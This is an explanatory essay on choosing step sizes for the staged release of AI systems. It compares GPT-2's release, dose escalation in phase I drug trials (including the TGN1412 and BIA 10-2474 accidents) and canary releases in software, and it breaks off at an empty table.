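# How large each step should be in the staged release of capable AI systems

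## What staged release is and what counts as a step

Staged release means making a new system available in stages, each wider than the last, with a decision between one stage and the next. AI companies use it because testing before release cannot show everything people will do with a system, or everything the system will do once many people have it. Other fields faced the same problem earlier. Doctors testing a new drug in people start with a low dose and raise it, and software companies send an update to a small share of users before sending it to the rest. In each case, somebody has to decide how large the next step should be. Small steps delay any benefits of the system, while a large step can spread a fault to millions of people before anyone notices it.

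### GPT-2

The best-known early case in AI is GPT-2, a language model (a program that writes text by predicting the next word) that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. The larger versions tended to write more coherently. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe the worry that people might use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. So in February OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the largest, with 1,558 million, in November. The three steps multiplied the size by about 2.9, 2.2 and 2.0, for a total increase of between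 twelve and thirteen times in nine months. OpenAI seems to have adopted this plan after the first release, since MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that the company had moved only in May from withholding the full model to what it called a staged release.

To gather evidence between steps, OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger models, watched online forums for signs of misuse, and published sample outputs from all four models so that others could build software to detect machine-written text. In August it expected to release the largest model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change the plan. It did not specify what finding would be bad enough to do so.

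OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model in November, although the evidence was mixed. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on texts of their choice) to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, whereas in August the company had thought a working system would probably need accuracy of at least 99.9%.

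One result that did count in favour came from Cornell University, where researchers asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The three larger models, with 355, 774 and 1,558 million parameters, scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 respectively. The first step up therefore added 0.65 points and the second added 0.19, less than a third as much, although each step roughly doubled the number of parameters. A credibility survey is a narrow measure of danger, but the result suggests that how much a developer scales up a model may be a poor guide to how much the risk changes.

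### From weaker versions to fewer users

Anyone could download each version of GPT-2 as it came out, so the stages never limited the number of users. OpenAI also could not take a version back. Developers have since kept many of their leading models on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet through an API. This lets them choose who gets access, monitor what users do, and revoke access.

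The meaning of the term has changed with the technology. *Staged release*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, notes that it no longer has a precise definition. It can mean starting with a weaker version, with a small number of users, or with some functions, such as fine-tuning, switched off. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, distinguish two practices. In one, the developer opens a hosted model to trusted partners or the public before publishing its parameters. In the other, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer gives access to a growing number of customers.

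*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) defines staged release as release over a predetermined amount of time. A timetable alone is a weak form of staged release, because the next stage opens on schedule regardless of what anyone has observed. Stages are useful when the developer decides between them, based on stated evidence, whether to widen, hold or withdraw access.

### Two ways to measure a step

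The obvious measure of a step's size is the expansion ratio, the quantity after the step divided by the quantity before it. The quantity may be users, organisations or, as with GPT-2, parameters. A step from 50 client organisations to 200 has an expansion ratio of 4.

Harm, though, comes from use. An exposure is one occasion on which harm could occur, such as a query, a task, a patient treated or a week of use by one person. The exposure ratio is the number of new exposures the developer expects before the next gate, divided by the number it has already observed. It compares the risk the developer is about to take with the evidence it has.

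The two ratios can differ a good deal. Suppose that a stage of N users ran for T weeks, which makes N × T user-weeks of experience. The next stage has R times as many users, and the developer reviews it after S weeks, so it will produce R × N × S user-weeks before anyone decides again. Divide the second figure by the first and N drops out:

exposure ratio = R × S / T

A developer that has watched 1,000 users for four weeks and then admits 10,000 has chosen an expansion ratio of 10. If it holds the next review after another four weeks, the exposure ratio is also 10. If it holds the review after one week, the exposure ratio is 2.5, the same as if it had admitted 2,500 users and waited four weeks.

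An earlier review can thus offset a larger expansion, but only for harms that show up before the review. A one-week review will miss a fraud that victims take three weeks to discover, however many users there are. The formula also treats all users as alike, though early users may be more careful than later ones. And 10,000 people still have the system at once, which matters for any harm that depends on how many people have access at the same time.

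The formula counts only the stage just finished. If the experience from all earlier stages still applies, the developer can draw on more of it. With a constant expansion ratio R and stages of equal length, the exposure ratio then approaches R − 1. Each stage therefore adds about as much experience as all earlier stages combined if the number of users doubles each time, and about nine times as much if it grows tenfold.

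### What a step can enlarge

So far, each step has given more people access to the same system, but a step can also change the system. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine features of a deployment that a developer can adjust in response to test results, and most of them fall into four groups. A developer can admit more users. It can permit more uses, for instance by lifting a ban on a high-stakes application. It can give the system more autonomy and more tools, so that a model that used to answer questions can now browse the web, run code or carry out long chains of actions. Or it can offer a more capable model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

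Of these, only the number of users gives a clean ratio. Nobody can say by what factor the range of uses grows when a company starts to allow medical advice. Counting exposures still helps if the developer counts them separately for each harm. A system that has answered a million questions has had a million exposures to the risk of a bad answer, but none to the risk of deleting a customer's files if it could not modify files. When it gains that power, there are no earlier exposures to that harm from which to calculate a ratio, so the developer is back at its first stage, however many users the system has. This is a reason to give a new power to a small group first, even when millions already use the rest of the system. Developers also have reason to avoid adding users and powers in the same step, because if something then goes wrong, they will struggle to tell which change was responsible.

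### What a stage is for

Developers have several reasons to release in stages, and the reasons call for different steps.

One purpose of a staged release is to learn from each stage. Solaiman and colleagues wanted findings from the smaller GPT-2 models to inform what they did with the larger ones. A stage meant for learning needs enough users, and a wide enough variety of them, for problems to appear. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early users. This would reveal a wider range of uses, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing their access after an unflattering finding.

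Another reason to release in stages is to limit damage. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that a flaw may do less harm if it is discovered during a gradual release, and that a developer can update or shut down a hosted system with little disruption while few customers depend on it. Limiting damage favors small stages, because the expected harm from a stage is the number of exposures times the chance of harm on each times the severity of that harm. Halving the exposures halves the expected harm, but it also halves the opportunities to learn, and this conflict causes most of the difficulty in choosing the size of a step.

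Staging can also give defenders time. OpenAI hoped that nine months would let researchers prepare against misuse of GPT-2 and let the public become a little more suspicious of what it reads. For this purpose, the length of a stage matters more than its size, and the stage should last as long as the defence takes to build. Solaiman finds no standard time frame, and writes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In the formula above, an early review offsets a large expansion, but it doesn't help defenders, who need the weeks it saves. Waiting also stops helping them once someone else has released an equivalent system. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research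 community, treats staged release as dependent on coordination among research groups.

The remaining purpose is to build the capacity to respond, which requires people to investigate reports, software to detect misuse, and a rehearsed procedure for withdrawing access. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends clear responsibilities for responding to incidents and, where the risk warrants it, drills. The capacity to respond limits how large the step can be. If a team can investigate 100 reports a week and the present stage produces 40, an expansion ratio above 2.5 will produce more reports than the team can handle, even if the system is no more dangerous per user.

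### How many steps a schedule needs

The expansion ratio also determines the number of steps. If each step multiplies the number of users by the same ratio R, increasing it by a factor of F takes n steps, where n is the smallest whole number for which R^n is at least F. Going from 1,000 users to 100 million is a 100,000-fold increase. The table assumes four weeks of observation before each step.

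| Expansion ratio | Steps needed | Total time | Share of users who are new after a full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20 weeks | 90% |
| 2 | 17 | 68 weeks | 50% |
| 1.33 | 41 | 164 weeks | 25% |

At a ratio of 1.33, the release takes more than three years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. With one-week stages, the same 41 steps take a little over nine months, about as long as the whole release of GPT-2, but harms that take more than a week to surface cannot influence the next decision. Starting with 10,000 users instead of 1,000 saves only a modest amount of time, since it removes one step at a ratio of 10, three at a ratio of 2 and eight at 1.33.

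The last column shows the drawback of larger steps. On a tenfold schedule, nine out of ten eventual users arrive in the final step, so the developer has evidence from only the first tenth when deciding whether to take it.

### Whether staging is worth the trouble

*Staged release* questions whether AI labs gain much from staging their releases. It argues that few releases advance the frontier by much, and that a small advance does not need smoothing. Staging also looks superfluous if a lab does everything else well, but that is demanding. It requires pre-release tests that reveal any dangerous abilities, a safety margin in case the tests missed something, resistance to users who try to get round the rules, and monitoring of user inputs, including fine-tuning data.

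The post also sets out when the argument fails. Staging will matter more once a fairly small gain in models' ability could enable catastrophic misuse. It also matters more for a lab that is bad at assessing risk before release or preventing misuse afterwards, and the author's impression was that no lab yet did all of this very well.

The objection seems right for a modest upgrade with unchanged permissions. Most of the experience with the old model carries over, so the developer does not start from zero exposures. A commenter on the post agrees, provided the new model has no unpatched weakness that somewhat broader testing would find. But a developer can hardly know that without the broader testing, and a small first stage is one way to do it. The post also focuses on misuse by outsiders and leaves out harms that grow with the number of users, which can appear even when the model has not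 changed. Its author claimed only that advances are small for now, so the claim needs checking again for each new model.

The post tentatively proposes that labs first release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software around a model that lets it take on longer tasks). Alternatively, labs could give fuller access only to trusted users, or to few enough untrusted users that the lab can and does monitor them closely. Under that last condition, the lab's capacity to monitor users limits the size of a step.

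Published guidance supports staged release but does not say how large each step should be. Shevlane and colleagues write that safe deployment "will often be a gradual process", in which a model's exposure to the outside world increases as testing and early, small-scale use provide evidence of safety. They add that a sufficiently capable model that behaves very differently from what its developer intended could pose extreme risks even in a restricted deployment, in which case no first step would be small enough. Gipiškis and colleagues describe starting with a small, selected group and widening it progressively. NIST suggests releasing first to a limited audience, such as cybersecurity professionals who can fix bugs before the model is widely available, and favours deployments that yield real-world evidence without significant risk of misuse. None of these recommendations specifies an expansion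 ratio, a number of stages or a minimum time between them. NIST comes nearest by advising a larger margin of safety where a risk is more severe or less certain, which tells a developer which way to adjust a step but gives no baseline size.

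## How drug trials choose the next dose

Doctors who test new drugs have had explicit rules for choosing the next dose since at least the early 1970s. In these trials, the expansion ratio is the new dose divided by the old one. At the gate, the doctors decide whether the people who took the last dose were well enough for others to take a larger one.

### What a phase I trial looks for

A phase I trial is usually the first test of a drug in people. Investigators typically give the drug to between 20 and 80 healthy volunteers in groups of three to six, called cohorts, and each cohort receives a higher dose than the last (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018, *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*). They measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and watch for side effects. Later, larger trials test whether the drug works and look for rarer harms.

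Most of the formal rules for choosing doses come from cancer trials, whose participants are usually patients with advanced disease and no other treatments left. Many cancer drugs kill healthy cells as well as tumour cells, so investigators expect serious side effects and try to find out how much patients can bear. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, define a dose-limiting toxicity as a serious adverse event that impairs a patient's usual activities and requires treatment. The maximum tolerated dose is the highest dose at which the risk of such an event is acceptable. In cancer trials the acceptable risk is often 25% or 33%, because doctors assume that higher doses of a cell-killing drug are both more toxic to patients and more effective against the tumour.

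Nearly all the rules assume that the risk never falls as the dose rises. This lets investigators use the results at one dose to judge another. If 20 mg harms half the patients, they can rule out 40 mg without testing it.

Investigators have to decide whether to raise the dose and, if so, by how much. Penel and Kramar (2012) complain in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?* that people often confuse the two decisions. The most popular rule for deciding whether to raise the dose, known as 3+3, doesn't specify how large the increase should be.

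### The 3+3 rule

Under the 3+3 rule, three patients receive the starting dose, one at a time and at least a week apart. What happens next depends on how many of them have a dose-limiting toxicity during the first cycle of treatment:

- If none does, the next three patients receive the next dose up.
- If one does, three more patients receive the same dose. If all three of those are free of toxicity, the dose goes up. Otherwise the trial stops.
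- If two or three do, the trial stops.

The maximum tolerated dose is then either the dose at which the trial stopped or, more cautiously, the one below it.

Since the rule is mechanical, anyone can work out how often it leads to a higher dose. Let p be the true chance of toxicity at the present dose. All three patients escape with probability (1 − p)³. Exactly one of the three has a toxicity with probability 3p(1 − p)², and the dose then goes up only if the next three all escape, which again has probability (1 − p)³. Adding the two routes gives

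chance of escalating = (1 − p)³ [1 + 3p(1 − p)²]

A dose that seriously harms one patient in ten has about a 91% chance of passing. The chance is about 49% if it seriously harms three in ten, and about 17% if it seriously harms half.

The rule can also stop a trial too early. Suppose that each of the first five doses carries a 10% risk, well below the 25% that the investigators would accept. The trial has about a 91% chance of getting past each dose, and so about a 61% chance of getting past all five. In the other 39% of cases it stops too early, and the drug may go forward at a dose too weak to work.

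Both kinds of error arise because three or six patients are too few to estimate a dose's risk precisely. Jaki and colleagues calculate that when one of three patients has a toxicity, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. When two of six do, it runs from 4.3% to 77.7%. The rule makes this worse by using only the results from the current dose, so a toxicity two levels down doesn't affect the decision. It also has no stated target risk, so investigators who could accept a 33% risk follow the same steps as those who could accept only 20%.

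Even so, 96.7% of the phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 used the 3+3 design, according to a survey cited by Jaki and colleagues. They suspect the design survives because doctors can explain it easily and run it without a statistician.

### How far apart the doses are

Cancer trials have traditionally used the modified Fibonacci sequence to set the size of each dose increase. In the original Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13...), each number is the sum of the two before it, and the ratio between neighbours settles at about 1.6. The modified version multiplies the dose by 2.00, 1.67 and 1.50 in the first three steps, and by 1.33 in every later step. A trial that starts at 10 mg would go on to 20, 33, 50, 67 and 89 mg.

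The ratios shrink to limit how far investigators can overshoot the highest safe dose. If the last dose was safe, the next can be at most the highest safe dose multiplied by the expansion ratio. Suppose the highest safe dose is 51 mg and patients have just tolerated 50 mg. Doubling would give the next cohort nearly twice the safe limit, while a ratio of 1.33 would put them about 30% over it. Early steps can be larger because investigators start far below the dose they expect to cause harm, which makes an overshoot unlikely. Larger early steps also spare patients from doses too low to help them.

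However, the steps shrink on a fixed schedule, regardless of what has happened to the patients. From the fourth step onwards, each dose is 1.33 times the last, whether the dangerous dose is one step away or ten. If the starting dose turns out to be a hundred times too low, the trial needs 14 steps to reach the right dose and has to treat at least 42 patients at lower doses on the way. Doubling the dose each time would take seven steps.

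The term "modified Fibonacci" also covers widely different dose increases. Penel and Kramar examined 81 cancer trials, published between 1997 and 2008, that were described as using it. The ratios between median doses at successive levels were 2.00, 1.50 and then 1.33 four times, followed by values between 1.24 and 1.35, so the typical trial was slightly more cautious than the textbook sequence. By the sixth level, the median trial had reached 7.8 times its starting dose, but the lowest had fallen to 0.9 times and the highest had reached 56 times. In 13 of the 81 trials, at least one increase was more than 50% larger than the sequence would have allowed. Penel and Kramar recommend dropping the term and listing the doses instead.

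The closest thing to a standard ratio in this field is 1.33, but it comes from convention rather than a calculation of acceptable risk.

### Letting the results set the step

Several newer designs make the size of the step depend on what patients experience. The simplest is accelerated titration. Investigators double the dose each time, often with a single patient at each level, until one patient has a dose-limiting toxicity or two have moderate side effects. After that they raise the dose by only 40% at a time. If the first trouble comes at 80 mg, the schedules compare as follows:

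| Schedule | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Dose 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling | 10 mg | 20 mg | 40 mg | 80 mg | 160 mg | 320 mg |
| Modified Fibonacci | 10 mg | 20 mg | 33 mg | 50 mg | 67 mg | 89 mg |
| Accelerated titration | 10 mg | 20 mg | 40 mg | 80 mg | 112 mg | 157 mg |

With one patient per level, accelerated titration reaches 80 mg after treating three people at lower doses. A 3+3 trial on the modified Fibonacci sequence treats at least 15 people before it reaches 89 mg. But under accelerated titration, the patient who takes 80 mg is taking twice a dose that only one other person has tried.

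The continual reassessment method goes further and uses the results from every patient at every dose. Before the trial, the investigators write down a family of curves, each giving the risk of toxicity at each dose, and say how plausible they find each curve. After each patient or cohort they update those weights by Bayes' rule. If x of the n patients at a dose had a toxicity, and a given curve puts the risk at that dose at p, then

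new weight ∝ old weight × pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

and they rescale the weights to add up to 100%. They then average the curves to estimate the risk at each dose, and give the next patient the dose whose estimate is closest to the target. Most versions start at the lowest dose and forbid skipping one that nobody has tried.

A real trial uses a continuous range of curves, but three are enough to show how the method works. Suppose the target is 25% and the investigators initially consider all three curves equally plausible.

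| Curve | Risk at dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Weight at start | After no toxicities in 3 patients at dose 1 | After 1 toxicity in 3 patients at dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 20% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 33% | 22% | 46% |
| Expected | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Mild | 1% | 2% | 6% | 15% | 33% | 41% | 11% |

After three patients take dose 1 without a toxicity, the averaged risk estimates are 11% at dose 2, 23% at dose 3 and 35% at dose 4. Dose 3 is closest to the target, but nobody has taken dose 2 yet and skipping doses is banned, so the next three patients get dose 2. One of them has a toxicity, and the estimates rise to 18% at dose 2 and 34% at dose 3. Dose 2 is now closest to the target, so the next patients stay on it. Without the ban, the second cohort would have gone straight to dose 3 on the basis of three good results at dose 1, and dose 3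 now looks too strong.

Continual reassessment treats an estimate that is somewhat too high as no worse than one equally far below the target. Escalation with overdose control, a related design, treats the two errors differently. Investigators limit the chance that the next patient's dose is above the maximum tolerated dose, then choose the highest dose within that limit. Suppose the limit in the example is 25%. After the second cohort, there is a 46% chance that the harsh curve is right, in which case dose 2 carries a 30% risk and is too strong. Overdose control would therefore give the next patient dose 1, while continual reassessment would stay at dose 2. Penel and Kramar add that investigators may also cap each increase at a doubling, however good the results.

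The two designs can disagree because an average doesn't show how bad the bad cases are. Jaki and colleagues give a table from a hypothetical trial with the same 25% target, in which the seventh dose has a 61% chance of carrying exactly that risk and a 10% chance of carrying more. A single step up, to the eighth dose, brings a 45% chance of a risk of 40% or higher.

Comparisons favour designs that use all the data. Jaki and colleagues report that 3+3 picks the dose nearest the target less often than model-based designs do. They also cite an analysis in which 35% of patients received the best dose under 3+3, compared with 55% under Bayesian designs that adapt as results come in. Continual reassessment can find the right dose consistently even when the assumed curve has the wrong shape. These are good reasons to prefer continual reassessment, but simulations usually assume that risk rises with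 dose, and the methods depend on that assumption. Simulations also leave out some practical difficulties. Investigators need a statistician to set the initial weights and have to collect and analyse results in real time, which Penel and Kramar warn can slow a trial. In one survey that Jaki and colleagues cite, only 20 of 1,235 phase I cancer trials used a Bayesian design.

More recently, regulators have questioned whether trials should look for the maximum tolerated dose. Many newer cancer drugs act on a specific target in the cell, and once they have blocked it, a larger dose may bring more side effects without more benefit. In guidance finalized in August 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends comparing several doses of a cancer drug instead of carrying the highest tolerable one forward by default.

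### TGN1412: a first dose given to everyone at once

Serious harm to healthy volunteers is rare. Karakunnel and colleagues cite an analysis of Pfizer's own trial sites between 2004 and 2011, where 11,028 volunteers received a drug under study and had 34 serious adverse events, none life-threatening. Two European trials did cause serious harm, and each exposed a weakness that a cautious dose ratio does not remove.

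The first, in London on 13 March 2006, tested TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates T cells, a type of immune cell. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the volunteers in intensive care, describe the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006). Eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. Headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, followed by fever and falling blood pressure. The drug had set off a massive release of the proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six men given the drug were critically ill, with damage to their lungs and kidneys. All survived, two after long periods of intensive organ support.

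The size of the dose steps played no part in the harm in the TGN1412 trial, because nobody had yet raised a dose. The starting dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight was 500 times smaller than the dose that monkeys had tolerated, a seemingly ample margin. Attarwala (2010) explains in *TGN1412* that the drug's target in monkeys may differ slightly from the human one, so a margin based on monkeys gave little protection.

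Because the infusions were so close together, an unpredicted reaction caused six medical emergencies instead of one. The eight infusions started ten minutes apart, so the last began 70 minutes after the first, by which time the earliest symptoms were due. Attarwala writes that the first volunteer was already unwell when the investigators infused the last. Waiting several hours after the first man to receive the drug would probably have spared the other five. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, an expert group that the British government set up afterwards recommended that, for novel and potentially riskier drugs, one person should receive the first dose and the investigators should wait long enough for any reaction to develop.

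### BIA 10-2474: a larger step after clean results

Ten years later, a volunteer in Rennes died in a trial whose early results had all looked reassuring. The Portuguese company Bial was developing the drug, BIA 10-2474, probably as a painkiller, and had hired a French firm, Biotrial, to run the trial. The drug blocks an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. About ten similar earlier drugs had not caused this kind of harm.

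*Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), by independent experts whom the French medicines agency (ANSM) called in, gives the fullest account of the doses. In the first part of the trial, Biotrial gave volunteers single doses, rising from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. In the second, each cohort of eight (six on the drug, two on a placebo) was to take a daily dose for ten days. The daily doses were 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 mg, with 100 mg planned. The expansion ratio was therefore 2 at each step except the last step taken, from 20 to 50 mg, where it was 2.5.

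Before that step, 84 people had taken the drug with no serious ill effects. Two volunteers on 10 mg had brief episodes of blurred vision, but the trial's monitoring committee discounted these, partly because nobody on a higher dose reported the same. On 10 January 2016, the fifth day at 50 mg, one of the six volunteers on the drug went to hospital and later died. Four others developed neurological symptoms of varying severity, and two of them still had problems with memory or coordination when they left hospital.

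ANSM's experts called the escalation too abrupt at the end, "whereas common sense would be in favour of the reverse". They thought the faster increase probably contributed significantly to the accident. They noted that there was no consensus or clear international recommendation on how to space the doses. They recommended avoiding schedules that multiply the dose by a constant ratio or, failing that, reducing the ratio towards the end.

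The 50 mg dose was 2.5 times the previous dose, but five times the last dose that the investigators had fully analysed. Laboratories needed time to measure how much of the drug was in volunteers' blood, and when the 50 mg cohort began, the latest measurements from repeated dosing came from the 10 mg cohort. Whenever results arrive one stage late, the step from the last fully analysed dose is the product of two successive ratios. If a trial doubles its dose each time, each new dose is then four times the last one fully analysed.

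The missing measurements mattered because, from about 20 mg a day, the amount of drug in the blood rose faster than the dose did. The body probably could no longer clear the drug quickly enough. In some volunteers on 50 mg, levels were still climbing on the fifth and sixth days. ANSM's experts thought it most likely that the drug had accumulated in the brain until it passed a threshold and began to act on something other than its intended target. This would explain why repeated daily doses of 50 mg harmed people when a single dose of 100 mg had not.

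It is doubtful that smaller steps alone would have prevented the accident. The first volunteer fell ill after a total of 250 mg, only 1.25 times the 200 mg that each member of the previous cohort had taken safely over ten days. At a ratio of 1.33, the next daily dose would have been about 27 mg, and that cohort would also have passed 250 mg, on its tenth day. Nobody knows whether slower dosing would have let the body keep up with the drug, or whether the volunteers would still have fallen ill, a few days later and less severely.

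But other evidence gave a reason to stop well below 50 mg. Animal studies had suggested that people would need 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely, but in the volunteers 5 mg was nearly enough. Any larger dose could add little to the intended effect and was more likely to cause unintended ones. ANSM's experts considered it logical to revise the plan once those results came in, but the investigators kept to the original schedule.

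In *Enquête sur des incidents graves*, the government inspectors d'Autume and Duhamel (2016) concluded that the trial's protocol broke no regulation and followed usual practice, yet did not protect the volunteers well enough. They judged that 50 mg was not a cautious enough dose, given that the blood measurements from the previous cohort were missing. The protocol required dose increases to stop if at least half of a cohort had severe reactions, but it had no rule for stopping partway through a cohort. On the morning after the first volunteer went to hospital, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose without finding out how he was or telling them what had happened. The inspectors counted these two omissions among three major failings. The third was that the companies took until 14 January to inform the authorities.

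The TGN1412 trial went wrong because the starting dose was too high and the volunteers were dosed too close together. In the BIA 10-2474 trial, the investigators raised the dose faster than evidence came in, and they had no rule requiring them to stop when the first person fell ill.

### Sentinels, staggering and the wait between people

The European Medicines Agency first issued guidance on such trials after TGN1412 and revised it after the accident in Rennes. Under the revised version, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), investigators are expected to plan for the uncertainty that remains at each step. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* (Reijntjes, Albayaty and colleagues, 2018) summarises a British regulator's account of the guideline. Under the guideline, developers should justify the starting dose, the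 dose steps and a maximum exposure in advance, and should adjust the steps as results from earlier cohorts come in. It also covers when to stop a trial and how to review data as they arrive.

The EMA guideline extends two precautions, sentinel dosing and staggering, to trials with repeated doses. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) defines sentinel dosing as giving one person in a first cohort a single dose ahead of the rest. Staggering means leaving a set interval between dosing one person, or small group, and the next. Regulators apply these precautions with some flexibility. The British agency accepts a trial without a sentinel if the developer justifies it. The German agency regularly objects when a sentinel is missing but very rarely objects to the size of the dose steps.

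A sentinel, who takes the drug before the rest of the cohort, helps most against harms that affect nearly everyone. Suppose six people in a cohort are due to take the drug, each with a chance p of serious harm, and the investigators cancel the other five doses if the sentinel falls ill. The expected number harmed is p + (1 − p) × 5p, compared with 6p if all six take the drug together. When harm is certain, as it seems to have been with TGN1412, using a sentinel reduces the number from six to one. When p is 10%, the number falls only from 0.60 to 0.55, because the sentinel usually stays well and the others then take the drug.

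The wait also has to be longer than the time the harm takes to appear. In London a few hours would have been enough. The Rennes trial used sentinels for single doses, where nothing went wrong, but not for repeated ones. A sentinel on 50 mg a day would have had to start at least five days before the others, so a one-day gap would have changed little.

Some harms take much longer to appear. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that investigators had given to 43 patients for two or four weeks in a pilot study without at first seeing any liver damage. In the next trial, a patient developed liver failure in the thirteenth week. The investigators stopped treatment for everyone, but the harm was already under way in seven more patients, who fell severely ill afterwards. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants. Reviewing doses every few weeks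 could not have caught this in time.

### From doses to AI systems

The dose ratios used in drug trials should not be applied to the number of users. A ratio of 1.33, which raises the dose by a third, makes sense for a drug because harm rises with the drug's intensity inside one person's body, sometimes steeply, so a patient on a larger dose faces a danger that nobody on a smaller dose faced. When an AI company goes from 1,000 users to 10,000, each user still receives the same system. Total harm may grow tenfold, but the risk to each user stays the same unless users affect one another or the new users use the system differently.

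Changes in what a system may do are a closer match to dose increases. An AI agent that writes software might work for ten minutes before a person checks it, then for twenty, then for forty. A purchasing agent might have a spending limit of $100 and later $200. These limits have units, so developers can calculate the ratio between one level and the next, and the possible damage from one run generally grows as the limits rise. It seems as sensible here as in accelerated titration to start deliberately low, take large steps at first, switch to smaller ones as the first signs of trouble appear, and forbid skipping levels.

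Analysis can also lag behind the staged release of an AI system, as it lagged behind dosing in Rennes. If a company is still examining records from the ten-minute stage when the twenty-minute stage ends, moving to forty minutes is a fourfold step beyond what it has analysed, although it is scheduled as a twofold step. The company can wait for the analysis or take a smaller step. If users gain nothing from runs longer than twenty minutes, it has no reason to go further, just as Bial had little reason to exceed 5 mg.

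Drug trials' cohort sizes are a poor guide for AI releases, though. Cohorts of three to six patients work in cancer trials, to the extent that they do, because investigators are looking for a toxicity that affects a quarter or a third of patients. An AI company would usually want to detect serious harms that are far rarer, and a trial with a handful of users would almost never reveal them.

Other permissions, such as access to a company's payment system, are all-or-nothing, and granting one puts the developer back at its first stage. This resembles giving a first dose, so the lessons of TGN1412 apply. The developer should start with a low spending limit and wait long enough after the first customer for a mistaken payment to come to light before adding a second.

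## How software teams choose the next share of users

Large web companies change their software many times a day, and any change can break something. To limit the damage, they send a new version to a small share of users or machines and compare the results with the rest before expanding the release. Engineers call this a canary release. Most published schedules multiply the share by between 2 and 10 at each step, while the later steps of a cancer trial multiply the dose by 1.33.

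### From one machine to all of them

One of the most detailed public accounts comes from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In comments to NIST, AWS (2021) reprinted an article by its engineer Clare Liguori that follows a change from when a developer writes it to when it reaches customers around the world.

Once a change has passed its tests, AWS installs it on "one box", which may be a single machine that serves at most 10% of the requests in its area. After at least an hour without trouble, the change goes to the other machines in that area, usually no more than a third of them at a time, and then to other areas. Nobody watches most of these releases. If too many requests fail or responses become too slow, the deployment system automatically restores the previous version, often before the engineer on call has looked at the problem. One box has its own alarm because it handles so few requests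 that its failures may hardly affect the totals.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook for engineers who keep services running, describes how a small release can make a serious fault hard to notice. If a new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, the failure rate of the whole service rises by just one percentage point, which engineers could easily attribute to something else. The fault is much clearer when they compare the canary, the part of the service running the new version, with a control group still running the old one. Comparing the whole service before and after the change is riskier, because people use it differently on different days, such as a Sunday and a Monday. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide to a widely used release tool, recommends a control group of the same size as the canary, started at the same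 time and given the same kind of traffic.

Engineers also have to decide what to compare. Google suggests no more than a dozen measurements, chosen for how closely they track problems that users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices, but processor load is a poor one because it can rise without affecting anybody, and engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary. The first, smallest stage should rely on unmistakable signs such as crashes, while larger stages can use subtler measurements.

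Some faults, such as a slow memory leak, take hours to cause trouble, so teams leave each stage running for a while before they widen it. AWS waits at least 12 hours after the first region and two to four hours after later groups of regions. It can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, so that hours with little traffic don't count as evidence that the change is safe. A typical change reaches every region in four or five working days. AWS avoids starting releases at night or at weekends, when engineers take longer to respond, and many of its teams avoid Fridays too.

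It is hard to say how many incidents these practices prevent. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* gives the navigation company Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

### Published schedules

Several companies have published the stages they use or recommend. Google's *Testing for Reliability* gives a rule of thumb of starting with 0.1% of traffic and increasing the share tenfold each day. GitHub (2021) used a 2% stage to catch most problems and a 20% stage to test with much more traffic. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* sets out a seven-day schedule for app updates. Microsoft's *Device registration overview* describes Autopatch, which updates client organisations' computers in "rings". Microsoft's archived article *Deployment rings make sequencing Windows updates fast and simple* describes updates for its own staff,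 with about 1,000 volunteers followed by six waves of 30,000 devices.

| Schedule | Running total after each step | Expansion ratios |
|---|---|---|
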